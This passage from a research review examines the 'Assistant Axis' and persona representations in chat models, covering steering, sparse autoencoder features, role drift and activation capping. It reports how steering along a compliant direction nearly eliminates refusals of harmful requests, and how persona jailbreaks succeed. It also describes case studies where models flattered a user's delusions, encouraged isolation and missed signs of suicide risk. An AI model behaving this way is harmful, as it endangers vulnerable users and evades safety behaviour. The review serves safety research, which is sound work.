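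These high similarities also depend on how they are measured. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares a direction for a misaligned persona in the pre-trained and chat versions of Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity was about 0.80 on the raw activations but only about 0.31 after whitening, which rescales the space so that directions in which all activations vary a lot no longer dominate the comparison. The two versions still shared part of the direction, but far less than the raw similarity suggested. The Gemma similarities could also shrink after whitening.

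Steering gives more direct evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the pre-trained versions. The pre-trained models then continued sentences that describe an unnamed speaker, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". The researchers collected 400 continuations of each sentence at each steering strength and had a language model sort them into categories.

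When the models were steered towards the Assistant, the speaker was more often a therapist, a consultant or someone else in a supportive profession. Religious and spiritual purposes became much less common in both Gemma and Llama. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

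Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters that the network learned in pre-training, and that post-training later added associations such as being an AI. Anthropic's summary of the work also links the axis to helpful, professional human archetypes. This is roughly what the persona selection model predicts. It also fits the finding by Moskvoretskii and colleagues that trait vectors from early in pre-training can often steer the finished chat model. However, the experiment doesn't show how much post-training changed the axis, because Lu and colleagues extracted it after post-training and only tested its effect on the network from before post-training.

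### Refusal and compliance lie mostly off the axis

Steering towards the Assistant reduces harmful answers, so the axis might measure how willing a model is to refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They extracted a compliant-persona direction by contrasting instructions to be compliant with opposite instructions, and a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. For the Assistant Axis, they contrasted prompts that bring out the default persona with prompts that disrupt it. This is simpler than the original procedure with 275 roles, so their axis is related to the original but may differ from it.

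| Cosine similarity at layer 20 | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |

The overlaps are probably real, since similarities with a random direction were all below 0.045 in size, but they are small. A shift of 10 units along the compliant direction moves the projection on the Assistant Axis towards the Assistant by only 1.0 in Llama and 1.27 in Qwen. A monitor that read only this axis, at this layer, would show the model becoming very slightly more Assistant-like as it became more compliant.

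Adding the compliant direction makes the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. When Zhong and Li added it at layer 20 and tested 313 such requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. They classed 56.2% of the steered Llama responses as degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly responsive, and just 42.2% as bypassing refusal.

They then removed the compliant component from the activations to see whether refusals returned. Removing it at layer 20 brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but this is weak evidence, because the removal undoes what the steering added at the same layer. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, because the steered activations have by then passed through two more layers. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The corresponding figures for Qwen were 75.7% and 32.3%.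 These results support a causal role for the compliant direction.

Zhong and Li changed something different from what Lu and colleagues changed, which is why their results only seem to conflict. The jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues studied replace the Assistant with another character, so bringing the Assistant back also restores its usual behaviour. A compliant persona, however, can still be an assistant that never refuses. The low similarity between refusal and the axis also fits Lu and colleagues' observation that steering towards the Assistant mostly produced harmless answers and few additional refusals. A model can therefore stay close to the Assistant end of the axis while an important part of its safety behaviour changes.

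### What one axis can miss

The axis measures distance from the Assistant, and many different characters lie at the same distance. Lu and colleagues give the example of an angel and a demon, which are about equally far from the Assistant. The projection alone does not show which of the two a model is playing, yet a model that has been playing the demon more often answers a harmful question that follows.

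The choice of roles also determines which differences look most important. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 240 questions but with 75 social roles on five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to large institutions such as the World Bank, represented by its president. The first component for these roles ran from small to large scale. Its cosine similarity with a direction built from the difference between high-level and low-level roles was 0.972 in Qwen3-8B and 0.960 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

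The default Assistant fell between the extremes of this scale, nearest to the third of the five levels in Qwen and the fourth in Llama. The similarity between the scale direction and the Assistant Axis was only 0.225 in Qwen and 0.349 in Llama, and the levels kept their order after Qin and colleagues removed the Assistant Axis from the activations. An Assistant that began answering personal questions in the voice of a ministry would therefore move only slightly along the Assistant Axis. The original study also contains a hint that the two directions differ, since its second component in Qwen and Llama ran from collective to individual characters.

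The Assistant Axis assumes that a single linear direction can represent the Assistant, which Lu and colleagues consider likely to be flawed. Some aspects of a persona may be represented nonlinearly, and others may exist only in the network's parameters and never appear clearly in the activations. One direction was not enough to represent the misaligned persona in Qwen2.5. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that different kinds of harmful training data produced largely distinct directions, with the largest overlap between insecure code and bad medical advice. If departures from the Assistant are equally varied, a single axis will detect some far better than others.

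A related problem affects experiments that add another direction to the activations and measure the projection on the axis. Adding any direction that overlaps with the axis moves the projection, even if the network does not respond to it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which builds a similar axis, handles this by measuring how far random directions move the projection for a given overlap. It counts only movement beyond that amount as a response by the network.

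Role elicitation adds more uncertainty. Claude helped write the roles, their prompts and the questions, so characters it didn't generate are missing. The models also can't play every role equally well. Lu and colleagues suggest using multi-turn prompts, or prompts that begin the model's answer, to elicit characters that a system prompt doesn't bring out.

The choice of models is another limitation. All three are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, whereas many current systems have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Lu and colleagues also ran the models without reasoning, the long written working that many newer models produce before an answer. None of the three was among the most capable models available. There is no known extraction of the Assistant Axis from a reasoning or mixture-of-experts model so far.

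The closest work on a mixture-of-experts model is by Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They gave Qwen3-235B-A22B prompts for 1,000 different personas and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. Instead of extracting an axis, they measured how many directions the personas effectively spread across, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

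where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. If four components have a variance of 4 each, the ratio is 16²/64 = 4. If one has 13 and the other three have 1 each, it is 16²/172, or about 1.5, even though the total variance is the same.

The model fine-tuned on insecure code had personas that spread across fewer effective directions than those of the original model or a version trained on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. Costa and Vicente trained only one model per condition, so the result needs to be replicated. If it holds, fine-tuning can change the shape of the whole persona space as well as the Assistant's position in it. Researchers would then have to extract the axis again after each round of training, because a projection onto the old axis might no longer measure the same thing.

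For reasoning models, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracts vectors for eight personas that describe styles of reasoning. The eight vectors span only about two to four effective directions, so this small set is low-dimensional too. The explorer persona was almost absent from the middle of the reasoning in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, but not in the study's three reasoning models. A reasoning model may therefore use personas in its reasoning that an axis built from chat models' answers doesn't cover.

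## System prompts and assigned roles: what remains of the Assistant

A system prompt such as "You are Jane, an English teacher" could change a chat model in two ways. The network might stop producing the Assistant and produce Jane instead, or the Assistant might play Jane as an actor would. In the first case, tests of the Assistant reveal little about Jane, and a company that gives its chatbot a name and a backstory has to test it again. In the second, some of the Assistant's habits should carry over to Jane. The Assistant Axis can't show which of these happens, because it measures only how far Jane is from the Assistant, not what the two have in common.

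### Splitting activations into features

*Many Are My Names* looks for shared parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is one of the directions, and the coefficient $f_i$ is zero for nearly all of them and positive for the rest. Researchers call a direction together with its coefficient a feature, which is active when the coefficient is above zero. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third, and training favours the description that uses fewer directions. Researchers have to name a trait before they can find its persona vector, but a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary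 without labels, so they have to work out afterwards what each feature does.

The study uses Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google with 34 layers, and published dictionaries of about 65,000 features each for layers 9, 17 and 22. The model wrote text in three settings. In the Assistant setting, it had no system prompt. In the Roleplay setting, a one-line prompt assigned it one of four roles: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; or a dog named Poppy. In the Story setting, the user asked for a story in which a character expresses a given emotion.

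The researchers expected emotion to bring out differences between speakers, so they rewrote 100 everyday messages to express each of 25 emotions, directed at the model, the user or a third person. This produced 7,500 messages for the Assistant and 30,000 for the four personas. Stories about 200 everyday concepts in 25 emotions added 5,000 samples, for a total of 42,500, each with a 50-token response.

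The researchers recorded the features active at the five boundary tokens between the user's turn and the model's, at "you" in the user's message and at "I" in the response. This gave between 11,755 and 31,357 features per layer, most of them irrelevant to who is speaking. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least 40% of samples at a boundary token, or 60% at a pronoun. They also reworded the framing, for example with "Respond as" in place of "You are", and dropped boundary features that disappeared, since those had only tracked the wording. Finally, they steered the model with each feature in both directions and kept those that an LLM judge found to have a consistent effect. This left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

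Another filter, which removed features that were about equally common everywhere, affects how to read the results. It uses the normalised entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 6}\sum_{c=1}^{6} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of a feature's activity that falls in category $c$, and the six categories are the Assistant, the four personas and Story. The researchers removed any feature with $H$ above 0.95. A feature equally common in all six has $H = 1$ and goes, whereas one equally common in the Assistant and the four personas but absent from stories has $H = \log 5 / \log 6 \approx 0.90$ and stays. The filter thus deletes whatever all the speakers share, story characters included. The remaining counts show how the settings differ, but they understate how much the Assistant and a story character have in common.

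### What the role-play personas keep

The researchers count a feature as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half its average in the setting where it is strongest.

| Features present in both settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and Roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Roleplay and Story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| Assistant and Story | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Fifteen of the features make other speakers more like the Assistant. Some add habits, such as comforting the user or offering help, and others make a character describe itself as an AI. Four features at layer 9 make the model discuss how it would play its part instead of playing it. None of the 50 random directions the researchers tried at each layer had effects like these.

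The habit features were active in 81.8% of Assistant samples on average and in 56.6% of role-play samples, but in at most 2.2% of stories. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all five speakers. The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using dictionaries trained by another team. In that model, nine habit and AI-identity features were active on average in 74.2% of Assistant samples, 56.4% of role-play samples and no more than 0.1% of stories. *Many Are My Names* concludes that role-play personas keep a core of Assistant features that story characters lack.

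A comforting feature is weak evidence that the Assistant is playing Jane, though. In the Assistant and Roleplay settings, a user expresses feelings and expects a reply, whereas in the Story setting the user only asks for a story. A kind teacher would also comfort someone who is upset, so the same feature could be active for any considerate speaker answering a person. Separating the two explanations would require a story character who replies to the user, or a persona who talks to nobody.

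The AI-identity features are more informative, because a dog persona has no obvious reason to share them with a language model. The broadest, at layer 9, was active in 47% to 98.9% of samples, depending on the persona, but it is the only one in this group that also appears in stories. A narrower feature at layer 22, for being Google's Gemma, was active in 11% to 67.7% of persona samples and almost never in stories. The robot persona shows the Assistant's core features most strongly, as one might expect of an artificial character, and Jane is closest to the Assistant in style.

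The personas also have less in common at later layers. Of the features that survived the filters, 24 are present in all five speakers at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. By layer 22, each persona has its own vocabulary and manner. The researchers leave open whether the personas are altered versions of the Assistant or new speakers assembled partly from the same components. Their results are evidence against the Assistant being completely replaced, at least with one-line prompts and short responses. A long, detailed character description might leave less of the Assistant.

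### Immersive Simulation Mode

Two features at layer 9 also appear in personas but usually not in the Assistant. They seem to separate speaking as a character from presenting one, and the researchers treat them as components of an "Immersive Simulation Mode". Feature 133 was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, in every story, and in at least 97.5% of samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, but in only 45% for Jane. Feature 4360 mostly marks the start of a performance. It was active in every story that a user requested but in only 20.5% of cases where the model continued an existing story.

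When Gemma plays Lyra, an elven archivist, it normally includes stage directions about her spectacles and velvet robe. With feature 133 suppressed, it begins, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." It keeps the character's name and job but speaks in the Assistant's manner. Amplifying the same feature while Gemma introduces itself as the Assistant turns the introduction into literary narration. These results fit the idea that the Assistant can play a part with more or less immersion. But a chat model may simply fall back on plain, friendly prose when its literary language is suppressed, and the steering was deliberately strong.

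The mode sometimes appeared when nobody had assigned a role. Feature 133 was most often active when users expressed stress (up to 23% of samples) or anger (up to 16.2%), and strong emotions about the user or the model triggered it more often than strong emotions about someone else. Playful messages could also trigger it, as when a user called the model a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle a quarrel over a shared drive, and Gemma began its reply by pretending to adjust its "digital spectacles".

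Llama has a comparable feature, which was not active in any of its single-turn Assistant samples. The researchers then ran a pilot with 12 emotional and 12 neutral opening prompts, in which another language model played the user for ten turns and kept up the emotional tone. In the emotional conversations, activation of Gemma's feature was high from the first turn and averaged 72% of its role-play level. Activation of Llama's feature started at zero and reached its role-play average by the fourth turn. In the neutral conversations, activation of both features stayed negligible.

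The pilot is more informative about Llama than about Gemma. The researchers chose the emotional prompts because they already triggered the mode in Gemma, so Gemma's immediate entry into it follows from that choice. Llama's gradual rise doesn't, but the pilot used only 12 prompts, and on three of them Llama kept repeating safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical. The researchers relate the mode to the drift along the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues measured in conversations without an assigned role.

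### When the assigned role is the user

Developers increasingly test AI agents on language models that play the customer, because recruiting people is expensive. These simulated users tend to stay patient and cooperative until the task is done, while real users get frustrated and leave. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in model activations, mainly those of Qwen 3.5 9B.

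Jeong and colleagues had the model reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Subtracting the average assistant activation from the average user activation largely cancels out the topic, which both reflections share, and leaves a direction from assistant to user. They call this a role vector, although it is the difference between two roles' average activations rather than the average for one role. The vector points away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they tested, especially accommodating, rational and cooperative, though the similarities are modest in size.

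Steering towards the user made requests shorter, more casual and less packed with information. At the most responsive layers, the steered model sounded more like a real user than the same model did when prompted to. In a harder test, the model played a confused student in a mathematics tutoring session, and Jeong and colleagues compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages containing | Real students | Simulated | Simulated, strong steering |
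|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Without steering, the simulated student who is meant to be confused hardly ever misunderstands anything and asks for clarification twice as often as real students do. This looks like the Assistant's diligence carried into another role, although a stereotyped idea of students could also produce some of it. Steering brings misunderstandings close to the human rate, but it pushes doubt and mistakes above that rate and barely changes how often the student asks for clarification. Too little movement along this one direction therefore doesn't explain all of the simulator's faults. Strong steering also makes simulated students with individual profiles less distinct from one another.

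The role also weakened as conversations went on. Across 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, the projection on the user direction declined with all four role descriptions that Jeong and colleagues tried. This is consistent with a return to the default, since the opposite end of the direction is the assistant's perspective. However, the projection is only a rough guide to behaviour. It correlated at 0.43 with a judge's ratings of similarity to real users, and at 0.31 after controlling for response length.

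### Scoring whether a role holds

Most research on assigned roles scores text instead of activations. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, define three measures, each based on an LLM judge $J(x, y)$ that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each of the character's $T$ lines, $r_1$ to $r_T$, with the role description $P$:

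$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with every earlier one, and a single contradiction is enough for the line to fail:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Question-answer consistency uses $K$ questions about the character. The reference answer $a_k$ comes from the role description, and $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the answer that the conversation supports by turn $t$:

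$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k})$$

As an invented example, a model has the role of a retired teacher who dislikes crowds.

| Line | Fits the role description | Fits all earlier lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I taught until I retired. | yes | – |
| 2. My sister phones every Sunday. | yes | yes |
| 3. I love a packed concert hall. | no | yes |
| 4. I never had brothers or sisters. | yes | no |

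Prompt-to-line consistency is 3/4 and line-to-line consistency is 2/3, and each measure misses the error that the other detects. Suppose there are two questions, one about retirement and one about crowds, and the answer about crowds is wrong from line 3 on. Then 6 of the 8 answers match, so question-answer consistency is 0.75.

A low score on any of these measures shows that the model has departed from its role, but not what it has turned into. Abdulhai and colleagues mention a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single turn, and they note that training on human preferences pushes models towards cheerfulness. If the model has gone back to being the Assistant, the failure is evidence that the Assistant persona persists under an assigned role. But the model might instead have begun to imitate its conversation partner, or stopped making sense, and neither would be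 evidence of a stable Assistant.

Lapses from an assigned role can't be pooled with drift of the Assistant itself, because the two can move a model in opposite directions. Suppose the default Assistant has a projection of 10 on the Assistant Axis and an assigned role has a projection of 2. In one study, a model playing the role moves from 2 to 7. In another, a model with no assigned role moves from 10 to 5. Both studies report persona drift of 5 units. Averaging the sizes gives 5, which hides that the first model moved towards the Assistant and the second away from it. Averaging the signed changes gives zero, as if neither had moved.

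### How long an assigned role lasts

Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that models drifted significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation (cited in Leins, Haase and colleagues, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, 2026). Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention decay. Attention is how a network weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one, and a growing conversation competes with the system prompt for it. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token role description would get half of it after 200 tokens of conversation and 5% after 3,800.

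Leins and colleagues show that much newer models still lose their roles. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. In each conversation, the model played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the role description. When nobody intervened, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

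No method stopped the later decline entirely. Repeating the role description during the conversation slowed it by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The most effective method slowed it by 87%, using a separate model to compare the student's recent symptoms with the earlier ones and write specific instructions for the next reply. That model worked from the same 18 items that the judges used to score the outcome, so some of its advantage may come from tailoring the instructions to those items.

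This drift may be a return to the Assistant, which is attentive and organised, but there are other possible explanations. Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms and the default persona because these drift very little. That is what we would expect if characters drift towards the default, but also if they start too near the bottom of the scale to fall much further. A real student might also show fewer symptoms late in a chat, after running out of complaints about school, and the study has no human comparison to rule this out.

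Some roles fade because the model loses track of who is speaking. When two language models talk to each other, one may gradually take over the other's language and attitudes, which researchers call echoing. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed only how they presented the conversation history to the client model, labelling each line as its own or its partner's. They asked the model about its concerns, emotions and motivations before and during the conversation, converted the answers into lists of numbers, and measured drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between them. The new labels reduced this drift in all three models they tested and, according to human raters, eliminated echoing. Some of the drift in such simulations therefore comes from the format of the transcript rather than the strength of the default persona.

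### Accumulated context or instability from the start

A role that fails late in a conversation may have weakened along the way or been unstable from the start. To separate the two possibilities, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, had a language model interview ten characters from each of eight systems. It asked each character ten questions about basics such as age, job and children, then 40 questions that built on the character's own answers, and then the first ten again. In a further test, Kim and colleagues repeated the ten questions in a new session, where the character could not see its earlier answers. They also gave the original interview to 63 people, who answered as themselves.

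| | Same answers, same session | Same answers, new session |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | not tested |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 |

OpenCharacter repeats 14% of its answers at the end of a long session and 59% after a reset, so the accumulated conversation causes much of the inconsistency. Consistent LLM recovers only to 31% after a reset, which suggests that its character was never stable. In Descriptive Persona, Twin 2K 500 and Nemotron, the context improves consistency because the model can look up its earlier answers, so a high score within one session may reflect copying. When a role description doesn't mention children or income, the model has to invent an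 answer, and it may well invent a different one in a new session.

Kim and colleagues repeated the new-session test with each system always choosing the most probable word and with the questions in a different order. The scores rose slightly for five systems but fell to 0.40 for OpenCharacter and 0.15 for Consistent LLM. For those two, changing the order of the questions was enough on its own to change basic facts about the character, so random sampling of words does not fully explain the inconsistency.

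Abdulhai and colleagues trained Consistent LLM with their own consistency measures as the reward, and report that this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. In the interrogation, it avoided contradicting itself in 96% of turns, slightly better than people at 94%, but gave a substantive answer in only 20%, against 86% for people. Many of its replies had nothing to do with the question. A character that says little of substance has few chances to contradict itself, so Kim and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean, which is low if either rate is low. They also check each answer against everything the character has said so far. One character gave a spouse's name, then said that a person with that name had died in 2004, and later dated the marriage to 2018. No two of those statements conflict, but the three together do, so a line-to-line consistency check would not detect the error.

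The interrogation covers only facts that a character states about itself, not its style, preferences or values. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept answering direct questions in character while their spontaneous behaviour drifted from the role. The high retest scores of the better systems are compatible with the steep decline in the ADHD study, because a simulated student can still report its diagnosis correctly after it stops showing symptoms.

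## Emotional and self-reflective conversations

A chat model can also move away from the Assistant persona without being asked to play a role. Lu and colleagues tested which conversations cause this by having language models act as users in four settings: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. The tested models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, received no system prompt, so any shift had to come from the conversation.

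For each kind of conversation, the researchers invented five users with short backstories and typical ways of using a chatbot, and a language model suggested 20 topics for each user. These 100 conversations lasted up to 15 turns. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each played the user in a full set, in case one of them simulated users in an unusual way, and people read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural. The researchers then averaged the activations of the responses at each turn and projected the averages onto the Assistant Axis.

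In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the projection ended far lower than in coding and writing conversations, where it fell slightly but stayed within the Assistant's normal range. The pattern was the same for all three models, whichever model played the user. The coding and writing conversations were short, however, and *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in coding sessions thousands of steps long.

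A low projection isn't necessarily a fault. The Assistant end of the axis is close to roles such as evaluator and consultant, and a good reply to someone in grief shouldn't read like a consultant's report. Some of the fall may therefore be an appropriate change in tone. Some may also be role-play, since strong emotion sometimes triggered Immersive Simulation Mode in a smaller Gemma model. We can't distinguish either of these from a loss of caution or honesty using the projection alone.

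### A gradual change or a response to the latest message

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift builds up over a conversation, as the word suggests, using about 15,000 user messages per model. They converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a linear regression to predict from it both the projection of the response that followed and the change in projection since the previous response.

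The embeddings predicted the position well, with an R² (the share of variance that a prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77. They predicted the change since the previous response poorly, with an R² of only 0.10. An invented conversation shows why this difference matters. In the first account below, every emotional disclosure lowers the projection by 2 and a coding question does not change it. In the second, the projection depends only on the current message.

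| User's message | Projection if changes build up | Projection if only the current message counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coding question | 8 | 8 |
| 2. Disclosure | 6 | 3 |
| 3. Disclosure | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Coding question | 4 | 8 |

If changes build up, each disclosure changes the projection by −2, so the projection differs after the first and second disclosures. If only the current message counts, the projection is 3 after both disclosures, but the change is −5 the first time and 0 the second. The regression results fit the second account much better.

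They even match it numerically under simple assumptions. Let $R$ be the R² for position, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects of one user message and the next. If each response depends only on the current message plus independent noise, the R² for the change should be

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{R(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-R\rho)}$$

With $R = 0.6$ and unrelated messages ($\rho = 0$), this gives 0.30. With $\rho = 0.5$, which is plausible for users who stay on a topic, it gives 0.11. So an R² of 0.10 is about what we would expect if nothing in the model's position carried over from earlier turns.

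However, the regression does not prove that nothing carries over from earlier turns. Lu and colleagues point out that each user message depends on the conversation so far. A message in turn 12 that refers to everything the user has confided contains much of the history, so its embedding may predict effects of that history. The regression also pools all four kinds of conversation. A model that always had a high projection in coding and a low one in therapy would produce a high R² even if the embedding predicted nothing within either kind of conversation.

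The researchers grouped the messages by meaning to see which ones mattered. Projections were lowest in responses to four types of message: demands that the model reflect on its own workings, demands that it describe its experience, requests to write in a particular author's voice, and disclosures of emotional vulnerability. Bounded tasks, technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions kept the projection high. Requests for an author's voice lowered it even though writing conversations as a whole stayed in the normal range, which again suggests that the individual message matters more than the kind of conversation.

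The cleanest test would put the same message after different histories, and one published case study comes close. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projection dropped. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, until it was back in the Assistant's range. Qwen had complied with every earlier harmful request, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. Since refusals had not recovered as fully as the projection, some effect of the earlier conversation seems to have persisted that the projection did not capture. This is a single conversation, and it began with a jailbreak.

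Long conversations alone don't push models away from their defaults either. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models across 100 turns with instructions to be cold or sarcastic. The cold characters became warmer and more human-like in all three models, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially in the DeepSeek and GPT models. Both characters moved towards the way each model normally behaves.

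In the models that Lu and colleagues tested, the projection onto the axis falls over a therapy-like conversation mainly because the user's messages become more intimate, and a practical question can raise it again. "Drift" is therefore a misleading name for most of what the axis measures. It is less certain whether behaviour recovers as quickly as the projection does.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

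Lu and colleagues next tested whether a model that has moved away from the Assistant is more likely to give harmful answers. They produced 2,750 opening exchanges by combining 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and recorded the projection of each response. They then followed every exchange with each of 440 harmful requests and measured how often the model complied.

The lower the projection in the first turn, the more often the second response was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 in size. This moderate relationship accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in harm rates. The rest depends partly on which character the model has become. For example, the demon is as far from the Assistant as the angel but more harmful. Responses near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm in this experiment.

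The experiment contains no emotional conversations, though. A role prompt moved the model, and that prompt was still in the conversation when the model received the harmful request. An instruction to be a demon can both lower the projection and encourage harmful answers, even if neither effect causes the other. A model that has moved the same distance while comforting someone has received no such instruction, so the correlation can't be applied directly to that case.

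The evidence on emotional conversations comes from case studies in which a person or a language model played the user. In one, the user discussed consciousness with Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, but the user kept insisting that it was doing more than pattern matching, and the projection fell. When the user later mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer.

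In another conversation with Qwen, the user had been through something traumatic and was afraid to tell anyone. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always listen, supported the user's plan to withdraw from others, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama began a similar conversation cautiously, then claimed a special relationship with the user, and finally responded with approval to a message it should have recognised as a sign of a mental health emergency. In all three conversations, the projection fell as the answers got worse.

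These cases show that such failures can happen without a jailbreak, but not how often, because the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem. The messages could also have lowered the projection and worsened the answers separately. To show that the position on the axis contributes to the harm, researchers have to change the position while keeping the messages the same.

### Activation capping

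Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the projection on the Assistant Axis. If $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ the axis at unit length and $\tau$ the minimum, the rule for each token is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the dot product, which gives the projection. Suppose $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, $\tau = 5$ and $h = (3, 1)$. The projection is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3, which is 2 below the minimum. The smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds $2v = (1.6, 1.2)$ and the activation becomes (4.6, 2.2), with a projection of exactly 5. An activation at (6, 4) has a projection of 7.2, so the smaller number is 0 and nothing changes.

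Ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere, whereas capping adds only enough to reach the threshold. Capping also leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. In the example, the projection on the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 0.8) is −1 before and after. If the difference between an angel and a demon persona lies in that direction, capping moves the demon persona closer to the Assistant but preserves that difference, at least at that layer.

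The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their earlier recordings, which is roughly the default Assistant's average. Most of those recordings were role-play, which projects lower than the Assistant, so this makes sense only if the percentile is counted down from the highest projection. Because many ordinary answers fall below the Assistant's average, a minimum set there raises their projections too, so capping affects normal conversation as well as emergencies.

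Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the researchers capped several adjacent ones, layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. This reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. It did not hurt scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved them. The researchers included the emotional intelligence test because they suspected that capping might damage the model's softer skills.

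These jailbreaks succeed so often without capping that a 60% reduction would still leave harmful responses to roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts. The true reduction may be somewhat smaller, because Lu and colleagues tested many combinations of layers and minimums on these prompts and reported the best one. The best combination in such a comparison usually does a little worse on new prompts.

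Even so, this result is better evidence of causation than the correlation, because only the activations changed while the prompts stayed the same. A low projection on the axis, or something closely tied to it, contributes to the success of these jailbreaks. Capping an unrelated direction, with an equally large effect on the activations, would help show how much of the reduction depends on this axis. The remaining harmful answers show that a model can have an Assistant-like projection and still comply, which agrees with Zhong and Li's finding that compliance lies mostly off the axis.

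The causal evidence is thinner for emotional conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed their case studies with the same user messages and capped activations. With the cap, Qwen discussed consciousness with suitable caution and stopped reinforcing the user's delusions. In the conversations about isolation, both models still offered support but encouraged contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. Keeping the messages fixed makes the comparison fair, but a real user would have reacted to the better answers, which might have changed the rest of the conversation. Three replays are also too few to estimate how often capping helps, and a cap calibrated on English text would need to be tested separately in other languages.

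### Emotional pressure on newer models

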